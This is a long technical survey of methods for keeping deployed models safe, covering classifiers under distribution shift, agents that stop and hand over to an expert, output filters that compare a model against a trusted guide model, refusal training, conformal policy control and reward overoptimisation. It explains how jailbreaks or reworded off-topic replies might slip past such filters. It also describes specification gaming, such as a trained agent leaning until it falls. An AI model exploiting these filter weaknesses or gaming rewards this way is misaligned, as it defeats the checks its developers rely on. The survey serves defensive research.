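*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) describes a model called TDS learning, in which the learner compares the two samples and either rejects the deployment distribution Q as a whole or returns a classifier. Any classifier it returns must have error at most ε on Q, and it must return one if Q and P are the same. Both requirements hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

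One of their methods compares the two samples' moments, which are averages of products of a few input features. If any moment differs noticeably, the method rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled cases. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, polynomials that nearly agree on P also nearly agree on Q.

In the blood test, the average level is 0.5 under P and 1 under Q, so this method would reject the whole deployment, even if θ were 0.6 and h were right about every patient. A hospital would learn that it should not rely on the classifier for its patients, whereas PQ learning could still classify some of them.

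A PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner by accepting the deployment whenever it rejects few inputs from Q. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse for learners that make no assumptions about P. A TDS learner that rejects has detected a difference between the samples from P and Q, and the proof's method amplifies such differences to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier. Others contain almost only deployment inputs, which the resulting PQ learner rejects.

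### Computational cost

Rejectron searches for rivals by finding the function in C that makes the fewest mistakes on an artificial dataset, in which each deployment input has the opposite of the label h gives it. This problem is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so the search can take far too long.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that PQ learning needs somewhat less. Their algorithm splits the inputs by predicted label, then trains classifiers within each part to pick out inputs that almost certainly come from Q. The split is necessary. Suppose the classifiers are lines through the origin, the familiar points are u and −u, and the unfamiliar points are v and −v. Every line that avoids these points has u and −u on opposite sides, so no line separates the familiar pair from the unfamiliar one. After the split, each part has one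 point from each pair, and a line can separate them.

They also showed that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning, under standard assumptions. A rule such as "fever and rash and stiff neck" is easy to learn when P and Q are the same. But an efficient PQ learner for such rules could also be used to efficiently learn DNFs, which are sets of these rules joined by "or", and most researchers believe that learning DNFs is intractable. By the 2026 equivalence, TDS learning without assumptions about P is just as hard. It is hard even for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

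This obstacle disappears for halfspaces if the learner can choose inputs for people to label before it sees any from Q. The 2026 paper on the equivalence gives an efficient PQ learner that estimates the weights from these labels and rejects inputs too close to the boundary. This suggests that developers should have clinicians judge some questions written to locate the boundary, as well as a random sample. But the algorithm may query any combination of feature values, and many combinations would not correspond to a question a clinician could read.

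The other option is to assume that P has a convenient form, such as a normal distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption to obtain the first PQ learners for halfspaces and several other classes that run in less than exponential time in the number of features. The method looks for a polynomial whose squared value is much larger on average in deployment than in training. It then rejects inputs where the polynomial's value is extreme, nearly all of which come from the shifted part of Q. The same technique gives TDS learners that tolerate small shifts, whereas earlier TDS learners could reject a deployment because of a tiny shift.

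*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias et al., 2026) makes this comparison separately for inputs the classifier labels 1 and inputs it labels 0. Whenever some polynomial is much larger in deployment for one of the labels, the algorithm rejects the inputs where that polynomial takes extreme values and searches again. The algorithm works if f always lies between two polynomials whose average gap under P is small. Earlier methods needed a small average squared gap, which can require polynomials of much higher degree. For rules that compare a quadratic polynomial of d binary features with a threshold, the running time falls from exponential to polynomial in d.

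The 2026 algorithm also has the best known error bound for cases where no function in C fits perfectly, but the bound is still loose. Suppose the best function is wrong on 1% of cases in training and 1% in deployment, and the learner may reject 10% of P. The error bound is then 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1 = 21%, plus ε.

### Agents that learn when to stop

An agent's action affects what it sees next, so a guarantee has to cover a whole run. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that imitate an expert. The learner has records of the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's states in the new environment. For a self-driving car, these might be full sensor logs from one city and dashcam footage from good drivers in another, which doesn't record how they steered.

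The SeqRejectron algorithm picks a policy that matches the expert's recorded actions, along with a small set of other policies, called validators, that also match them. The agent follows the chosen policy until a validator would act differently, then stops. The algorithm chooses the validators so that, whichever matching policy is the expert's, the agent will probably stop before it first acts differently from the expert.

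If the policies are deterministic and the expert's policy belongs to a known finite class Π, about log|Π|/ε² runs from each environment are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The agent then stops in at most a fraction ε of training runs, and its extra loss before stopping in the new environment is at most ε times the largest possible loss of a run. The number of runs needed does not grow with their length H unless Π does, whereas applying Rejectron separately at every step would multiply that number by H². When policies choose actions at random, a single difference in actions means little, so the agent adds up the differences in action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a budget.

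Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in which the expert takes over when the agent stops. They trained the agent on 30 expert runs and set the budget to allow handovers in about 5% of training episodes. The table shows the share of the performance gap between the agent alone and the expert that handovers closed in the new environment.

| Environment | Change | Gap closed | Training episodes with a handover |
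|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These are good results, but an agent that handed control to the expert at the start of every new episode would close the whole gap. The guarantee doesn't limit handovers in the new environment, and Goel and colleagues warn that a large shift can cause a handover in nearly every episode. They also assume that the expert can take over at any time without penalty.

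Outside Pendulum, a plain ensemble and a random choice of validators did about as well as SeqRejectron's selection. Whether the validators could disagree mattered more than how they were chosen. In BipedalWalker, validators trained to disagree with the agent on the new states closed 51% of the gap, compared with 16% for near-copies of the agent. The validators in the CoinRun follow-up's ensemble may also have disagreed too little.

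Stopping didn't help when the agent stayed in familiar states. After a single shove at the start of a BipedalWalker episode, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the later states resembled those in training.

### Large neural networks

To apply Rejectron to the health assistant, developers could train a linear classifier on the model's 4,096 internal numbers to predict the clinicians' verdicts. Its VC dimension is 4,097, so reducing ε* to 10% would take about 61 million checked answers. The VC dimension of a whole network grows at least roughly with the number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion, the bound would guarantee nothing for fewer than about 200 billion cases.

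A large network can also fit 3,000 labels and give almost any answers elsewhere, so for nearly every new input, some rival disagrees with the original model. Ginsberg and colleagues call this uncontrolled overfitting Rejectron's most significant practical problem, so they require rivals to perform about as well as the original on familiar cases held back from training. Rejectron also makes n + 1 copies of each labelled case to prioritize agreement on those cases, which turns 3,000 cases into 9 million. Ginsberg and colleagues instead weight each of the m deployment inputs by 1/(m + 1), so that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than agreeing on one more labelled case. These changes make the search practical for neural networks, but Rejectron's theorem no longer applies.

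Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks that come with proofs. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and meet a further condition on their spread. For more general networks, it grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. With 100 such neurons, one hidden layer and a target error of 0.1, the running time includes a factor of about 2^20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the method is not feasible for anything close to a modern language model.

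In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) report that the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, despite its theoretical guarantees, performed poorly against strong attacks in a practical deep-learning setting. They did better by assuming that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Like the earlier method, their defence uses the unlabelled test images and may reject some of them. It reached 73.9% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result. The assumption of small pixel changes has no obvious counterpart for patients' questions.

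Even a perfect search would not remove the requirement that f stay the same. An update to the assistant can change its answers even if the questions stay the same, and comparing P and Q would not detect this or a new treatment guideline.

The need for deployment inputs is easier to meet. A hospital could record questions for a week before launch while hiding the assistant's answers from patients, and repeat this as the questions change. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest running the check daily and flagging past cases for inspection, although a flag comes too late for a patient who has already acted on an answer. They warn against rejecting inputs instead of collecting representative data, because the system may more often turn away people from groups missing from the checked cases.

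*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies algorithms that handle inputs one at a time. Some inputs come from a fixed clean distribution and others from an attacker, and the learner receives the correct label after each one. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives an algorithm for a known clean distribution. Over T inputs, it makes on the order of d log T mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average, however many inputs the attacker adds. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) give an algorithm that works when the clean distribution is unknown, but they prove only that its error rate tends to zero, and only against an attacker who does not adapt to the learner. For the health assistant, either algorithm would need a clinician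 to judge every question afterwards, removing most of the benefit of automation.

Searching for disagreement is more practical as an alarm for a whole batch of inputs, as in the test by Ginsberg and colleagues. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between models to detect shifts that make a deployed model worse, with few false alarms for harmless shifts. They tested the method on a large hospital dataset.

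## Filtering outputs by comparing them with a trusted model

Someone who wants the health assistant to plan a tax fraud can vary the request in endless ways, such as by rewording it, translating it or adding a string of odd characters. A detector that screens inputs has to recognise every version. But the plan must appear in the reply whatever the prompt was, so a filter on outputs needs to check only the text that the system is about to send.

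One way to check a capable model's output is to compare how probable the text is under that model and under a more limited model that people trust. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this comparison to keep a system on topic, with a guarantee that holds for every prompt.

### The VALID algorithm

Their method, VALID, uses a large general model L and a small guide model G, which has trained only on text from the intended domain, such as medical answers. Given a prompt x, it works as follows:

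1. L writes a candidate reply y of N tokens.
2. G computes G(y), the probability of that text, without receiving the prompt.
3. The system releases y if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all. If every attempt fails, the system abstains.

With k = 5, L may give the tokens in a reply, on average, up to 2⁵ = 32 times the probability that G gives them.

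The threshold grows with N because small differences per token multiply. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to each token of a medical reply and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio L/G is then 2^10 = 1,024 for a ten-token medical reply but only 10² = 100 for a two-token off-topic reply, so any fixed limit that accepts the medical reply also accepts the off-topic one. The base-2 log ratio per token is 1 for the medical reply and 3.3 for the off-topic one, so a k between these values separates them at any length.

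### Deriving the bound

On any one attempt, the system can release y only if L writes it and it passes the test. If y passes, then L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), which is the test itself rearranged. If y fails, the chance of releasing it is zero. Either way, the chance is at most 2^(kN) · G(y) per attempt. Adding up at most T attempts gives

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y),

where M(y|x) is the probability that the whole system replies to x with y. The right-hand side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

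For example, if G gives the tokens in an off-topic reply of N = 20 tokens a geometric average probability of 2^−8, then G(y) = 2^−160. With k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2^100 · 2^−160 = 2^−60, or about one in 10^18. Each additional token with probability 2^−8 divides the bound by eight. If the average probability were 2^−5 or more, the bound would be at least 1 and would not limit the reply's probability.

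To get the text they want past the filter, an attacker needs a prompt that makes L unlikely to produce it, and then has to wait for L to produce it by chance. Emde and colleagues give the example of the reply "The cow drinks milk". If the system rejects it as an answer to "What does a cow drink?", ordering the model to repeat the sentence moves it further from acceptance, because L becomes more likely to write it and the ratio rises.

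### One text or all of them

The bound applies to one exact text, but any wording of the tax plan would serve an attacker, and the bounds for all the wordings add up. If each of the 20 tokens in the example had eight interchangeable options, there would be 8^20 = 2^60 versions of the reply. With a bound of 2^−60 on each, the total probability of these versions could be as high as 1.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute a useful bound on the total probability of an off-topic reply, so they define a domain certificate ε as the largest bound on the probability of any single off-topic text that could do harm or that someone would want to extract. Since nobody can list all such texts, they compute ε over a finite collection of off-topic texts. The certificate therefore covers every possible prompt but only a sample of the outputs.

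### Results on medical questions

In the medical test, L was Llama 3 8B and the guide was a model with 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues trained the guide from scratch on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset about biomedical research, and then on some of L's replies. The off-topic texts were answers to general-knowledge questions.

As a plain detector, the ratio rejected 99% of the off-topic texts and 1% of the medical ones at its best threshold. A certificate as strong as ε = 10^−5 with a single attempt needed a stricter threshold, which rejected 15% of the medical texts. The text with the highest bound in the collection sets ε, and most of the individual bounds were much lower. With k set to reject 10% of medical texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had bounds below 10^−10.

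Emde and colleagues suggest that a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year needs an ε of about 10^−9. With an ε of 10^−5, the bound would allow the worst text to appear up to nine times a day if every request were a perfect attack.

The unfiltered model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10^−5 and to 47.7% with one of 10^−10. A question counted as correct only if L picked the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer written out in full. These scores therefore do not measure how often the filter would have accepted L's own replies.

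The filter did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. It scored 37.1% even at ε = 1, which excludes nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10^−10. Emde and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the guide was trained on PubMedQA and many of the exam answers were unlike its training data. The filter at least erred towards withholding answers, but a hospital would still need a guide trained on the kind of answers its patients need.

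Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejection rate at most thresholds, while the bound grew only fivefold. Extra attempts help only if L's replies vary from one attempt to the next.

Deploying the guide alone would also keep the system on topic, but small models are poor at the task. In a toy test with sequences of characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced a valid sequence 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the larger general model.

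### "Once a year"

Because G never receives the prompt, VALID can release a reply that fits the right domain but answers a question from another domain. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same reply may pass the filter when someone asks how often to shower, although it is then off topic and bad advice. One remedy is to train L to restate the question in its reply, so that "shower" appears in the text that G scores. Very short replies remain a problem, and the medical test excluded replies with fewer than ten tokens.

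It is also much easier for a reply to stay on topic than to be correct. Suppose the health assistant gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult as 10 g instead of 4 g. Even if the wrong number were a thousand times less probable than the right one under G, it would add only about 10 to the log ratio, and a 20-token reply with k = 5 has an allowance of 100. The wrong reply would probably pass whenever the right one did.

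Training the guide only on answers that clinicians have approved would not solve this. The 3,000 approved answers are far too few to train a language model from scratch, and one wrong number would still make little difference to the score. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide probably cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can keep the assistant's answers on medical topics, but it does not extend the clinicians' judgements about which answers were acceptable to new answers.

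### Guides that start from a pretrained model

A guide model trained from scratch has very little knowledge, so Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) start from Llama 3.2 1B in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*. Without further training, Llama works poorly as a guide because it has learned to predict text on every subject. It tended to rate off-topic answers as more medical than the medical ones, with an AUROC of 0.29. They therefore trained it on 20,000 medical answers and about as many off-topic ones.

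Their method, PRISM, has several versions. PRISM-GA raises the probability of medical text and lowers that of off-topic text. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each text a single score. The proof above does not require G's probabilities to add up to 1, so it also works for any positive score that does not depend on the prompt.

On PubMedQA, Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 72.5%. With PRISM-GA it scored 65.5% at a certificate of 10^−5 and 45.1% at 10^−10, and with PRISM-BC it scored 72.4% at both. With VALID it scored only 31.8% and 0.4%, far below what Emde and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues used the published guide, but their collection of off-topic texts was more varied and included real chatbot conversations, which probably explains the gap. A certificate depends on the worst text in the collection, so a harder collection makes the same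 filter look much weaker. A quoted certificate should therefore come with a description of the texts it covers.

The difference was smaller when the filters only had to detect off-topic replies. On real conversations from a source that PRISM had not trained on, VALID had an AUROC of 0.97 and PRISM-BC had 0.999. But VALID had to reject more than half of the valid medical answers to give any certificate below 1 on those conversations, while the two best versions of PRISM could do so by rejecting fewer than 20%.

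Zhang and colleagues also tested two kinds of deceptive text. For the first, a language model wrote maths problems as medical stories. VALID rejected 86% of them but also 17% of genuine medical answers, whereas PRISM-BC made no mistakes. For the second, a Llama model wrote convincing explanations for the opposite of the correct medical answer. PRISM-BC detected these with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for VALID and 0.84 for the untrained Llama guide.

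Style may account for some of the apparent progress on correctness in the result on false explanations. About a third of PRISM's off-topic training texts came from a Llama model too, so PRISM-BC may have partly learned to recognise Llama's writing. PRISM's guide also works without the prompt, so it has the same problem with "Once a year".

### Training a model to refuse other topics

A developer can also train the model itself to turn down requests outside its purpose, which Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, call scoping. They compared several methods on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest was a system prompt telling the model to answer only certain kinds of request. The others added training:

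- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to examples of unwanted requests.
- DPO, a form of preference learning, trains on pairs of replies, with the refusal marked as the better one for unwanted requests.
- A probe of the model's activations decides whether to refuse.
- Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations of unwanted requests so much that it can no longer answer them properly.

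The table gives average refusal rates for Mistral 7B when its permitted tasks were maths and working out the results of described programs. Every method included the system prompt.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused, kinds used in training | Unwanted requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
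| DPO | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

A system prompt is not enough. Every other method handled the kinds of request it was trained on, but fine-tuning let through about half of the new kinds. Fine-tuning improved greatly when the examples of unwanted requests were more diverse, while circuit breakers did relatively better when there were few kinds of example. Circuit breakers also held up best against adversarial prompts, though they were hard to tune.

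The models are old and results vary widely between tasks, so the exact averages matter less than the drop from familiar to new kinds of request. None of these methods provides a bound, and a new jailbreak could defeat any of them. But they do use the prompt, so a model that has learned to refuse questions about showering would not answer "Once a year". A developer could use such a model as L and apply VALID to its outputs.

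### Clipping a new policy against an old one

A guide that covers only the topic of a reply is a weak standard. Suppose the hospital has used an older, cautious assistant for a year and knows how often its replies led to harm. That assistant is a better reference because its record covers the quality of its replies as well as their topic. The hospital now wants a newer assistant that helps more people, but has no record of how the new one behaves with patients.

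Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the old system's record to decide how far the new one may depart from it. Let π₀ be the reference policy and π the new policy. In situation x, the constrained policy gives action a the probability

π_β(a|x) = min(π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x)) / ψ,

where ψ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy keeps its own probabilities, except that none may exceed β times the reference probability before the division by ψ.

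For example, an assistant might respond to a patient's message by either referring the patient to a clinician or giving specific advice. The reference policy chooses these with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the new policy with (0.2, 0.8). With β = 2, the caps are 1.8 and 0.2. The new policy's probability of referring the patient stays at 0.2, and its probability of giving advice falls from 0.8 to 0.2. These add up to 0.4, so dividing each by 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.5).

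The constrained policy now gives advice five times as often as the reference policy, although β is only 2. Dividing by ψ raises every probability, so the limit on the ratio is β/ψ, which here is 2/0.4 = 5. Prinster and colleagues call β a bound on the likelihood ratio, but this is true only before dividing by ψ. Their guarantee still holds because they use the final probabilities to choose β. In this example, any β up to about 0.22 gives the reference policy, and any β of 8 or more gives the new one.

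For text, nobody can compute ψ, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Rejection sampling avoids computing it. The new policy proposes a reply a, and the system accepts it with probability min(1, β · π₀(a|x) / π(a|x)); otherwise it samples another. In the example, the system accepts every referral and a quarter of the advice. Out of 100 proposals, it would accept about 20 referrals and 20 pieces of advice, which gives the required (0.5, 0.5).

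VALID abstains after T failed attempts, whereas this sampler keeps drawing proposals until it accepts one. Its probabilities therefore rise by a factor of 1/ψ, the average number of proposals it needs, much as VALID's bound rises by a factor of T.

### Choosing β from the old policy's record

Earlier methods that used a likelihood ratio as a safety filter left developers to tune the threshold, and the usual KL divergence penalties in training also require tuning. Prinster and colleagues instead ask the user for the average loss they will tolerate, α, and then calculate the threshold, β, from recorded data.

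Suppose the record has 1,000 replies to messages like the one above: 900 referrals, of which 9 turned out badly, and 100 pieces of advice, of which 20 did. The reference policy has a failure rate of 2.9%. To estimate the rate under another policy, we weight each reply by that policy's probability of choosing it divided by the reference policy's. For (0.5, 0.5), a referral has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a piece of advice 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted number of failures is 9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5 ≈ 105, and the weights add up to 1,000, so the estimate is 10.5%.

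Taking the largest β with an acceptable estimate would favour values whose estimates are low by chance, as it does with thresholds for abstaining. Conformal policy control therefore uses a correction similar to that of conformal risk control, adding an imaginary next case with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, B. Here the weight is 5 and B is 1, so the estimate becomes (105 + 5) / (1,000 + 5), or 10.9%. The method then tries values of β from the smallest upwards and stops at the last one before the estimate first exceeds α.

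With a tolerance of 5%, it would stop at a β of about 0.5. The constrained policy is then (0.8, 0.2), and the adjusted estimate is (48 + 2) / (1,000 + 2), or 4.99%. The hospital could let the assistant give advice twice as often as before, but not five times as often.

### The theorem and its stability term

The theorem requires that the reference policy's expected loss is at most α, that every loss lies between 0 and B, and that every policy gives some probability to anything that another policy might do. The search must also find an acceptable β. The expected loss of the constrained policy is then at most

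α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε is a limit on the average relative change in β when one case in the record replaces another, so it measures how unstable the choice of β is. If α is 5%, B is 1 and ε is 1%, the bound is 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or 5.95%.

The extra term is necessary because the risk can both rise and fall as β grows. The new policy might be safer than the old one in some respects and more dangerous in others. Angelopoulos had the same problem with losses that do not fall steadily, and also used a stability condition. Clipping makes the policy change smoothly with β by construction, so the theorem needs no assumption about how smoothly the harm changes.

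The theorem applies to exact weights. When a system improves over several rounds, its recorded cases come from several policies, each of which depends on earlier data, and computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the cases. Prinster and colleagues replace the past policies with a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so their experiments test an approximation that the theorem does not strictly cover.

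### Three experiments

The experiment on medical questions tests a related extension of conformal risk control, which Prinster and colleagues developed for the same paper, rather than clipping. They took an existing dataset of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, already split into separate claims, and removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those left. Like the selective error, this share can rise as the filter gets stricter, so standard conformal risk control gives no guarantee. Over 25 random splits of the data, their method kept the average share at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

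The second experiment does use clipping. A model chose which cases to learn from in three datasets, which covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues used an artificial rule to forbid some cases, and designed it so that the cases the model was most uncertain about, and would therefore tend to choose, were likely to be forbidden. The method kept the violation rate at the 20% target while the model's predictions improved. The predictions sometimes ended up better than without the constraint.

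In the last experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Some sequences break the problem's rules, just as some proteins cannot be made. Without control, over 80% of the proposals soon broke the rules, but control kept the rate near the chosen limit. When that limit was above 60%, the best results were also slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

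These results support the method as a way to explore efficiently, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for the health assistant. A limit of 20% or 60% is far above what a hospital could accept, a computer could check every violation automatically in the experiments, and no experiment clipped a large language model that was answering people.

### Average risk and a stable mix of situations

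Like conformal risk control, the theorem limits only an average over situations and over the records the developers might have collected, so it does not protect the patients who ask about one rare drug. Prinster and colleagues say the guarantee is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy to a population than to making decisions about a single case.

The mix of situations also has to stay the same, because the weights correct for changes in what the assistant does but not in what people ask. If a new illness appears, or attackers use prompts that are not in the record, the hospital has to collect new data from the reference policy and choose β again. VALID's bound would still hold against the attackers, since it applies to every prompt, but it would not prevent a wrong answer about the new illness.

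Long replies could also cause difficulty because β, unlike VALID's limit, does not grow with the length of the reply. If the new assistant gives each token of a reply 10% more probability than the old one does, the ratio for a 200-token reply is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. With β = 100, the sampler would accept that reply about once in two million proposals, so nearly everything it released would be something the old assistant was already fairly likely to write.

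## Keeping an optimised model close to human behaviour during training

Clipping restricts a model after training, but developers can also limit how far training moves it from a reference policy. This matters because training a model to earn high scores tends to push it towards outputs that nobody has rated.

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training adjusts the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Suppose clinicians compare pairs of a health assistant's replies and usually prefer the more thorough one. The reward model may learn that longer replies are better, which is roughly true of the replies the clinicians saw. Training could then make the replies longer than any that a clinician has judged. In general, optimising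 for high scores produces good replies but also some that the reward model overrates, and stronger optimisation produces more of the overrated ones.

### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices between pairs of replies, then optimised a chat model against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

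They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the new policy π from the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the log of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If every output the new policy produces is 100 times as probable as before, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

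The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 replies uses about 6 nats. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

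where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the divergence. If the best result comes at 2 nats, all of the gain has gone by 8. They chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted at n = 60,000.

If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never drop. The gold score does drop, so the reward model must be making errors of another kind, such as large ones on unusual replies.

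Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, also overoptimise, and that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning fits them too.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In its model, the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the best of n random replies is about σ√(2 ln n) above average. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K replies, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and nothing is known about the rest. If a share p of replies is relevant to any one prompt, the gain is therefore also at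 most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 4.6 nats (ln 100). In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve in √(ln M) explained 95–99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled replies rather than training a policy, and they used no human preferences.

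### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard in RLHF is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

average reward − η · KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger η keeps the model closer to the reference policy. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/η)

Suppose the reference policy gives a bad reply 1% of the time and a good one otherwise, and the reward model wrongly scores the bad reply 2 points higher. With a penalty weight of η = 1, the odds of the bad reply rise by a factor of e², or about 7, and its probability rises to 6.9%. With η = 0.2, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to 99.6%. The penalty protects patients only if η is large compared with the reward model's errors.

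Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They also point out that a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

### Quantilization

Another option is to limit how much more probable any single action can become. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes one such method, quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed there. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and samples one in proportion to its reference probability.

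No action a becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was, because the method removes the other actions and divides what remains by q. If h(a) ≥ 0 is the expected harm from action a, then

Σ_a π(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a π₀(a) h(a).

Suppose clinicians' own replies would cause serious harm once in a million replies, and the assistant is a quantilizer that samples from the top q = 1% of the replies they might write, ranked by estimated value. The assistant's rate of serious harm is then at most 100 times theirs, or one in 10,000, and it reaches that rate only if all of the harmful replies are in the top 1%. At 100,000 questions a day, the clinicians would cause harm about once every ten days and the assistant up to ten times a day. The bound holds however wrong the estimated values are, but it is low only if the reference policy, here the clinicians' own replies, rarely causes harm.

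A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against rare harms. This quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the clinicians. Another policy with the same divergence could cause the one-in-a-million harm in about 38% of its replies. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so a policy can concentrate most of its divergence on one kind of output.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that quantilization gives the best possible guarantee when the estimated values may miss harms of any size but only limited benefits. The guarantee disappears if the missed benefits can also be of any size. Carey tested the method on three games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned until it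 fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximising agent in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 1% also did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

The bound also weakens over a series of choices. If the assistant quantilizes three replies in a row at 1%, a particular sequence can become a million (100³) times as probable. A developer can avoid this by applying the method once to whole conversations or plans, but ranking and sampling those are harder.

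### Uncertain reward models

A reward model normally gives one number and no sign of how reliable it is. Developers can train an ensemble of reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of doing this are versions of one formula,

−η ln(average of e^(−r/η)),

where the average is over the models' scores r. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 2 and the others give it −1. As η grows, the formula approaches the mean, 1.4. As η shrinks, it approaches the lowest score, −1. At η = 1 it gives 0.43. A popular approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by 2η, gives 0.68. It is exact for normally distributed scores but can be far too pessimistic when η is small. At η = 0.1 it gives −5.8, below the score from any of the models.

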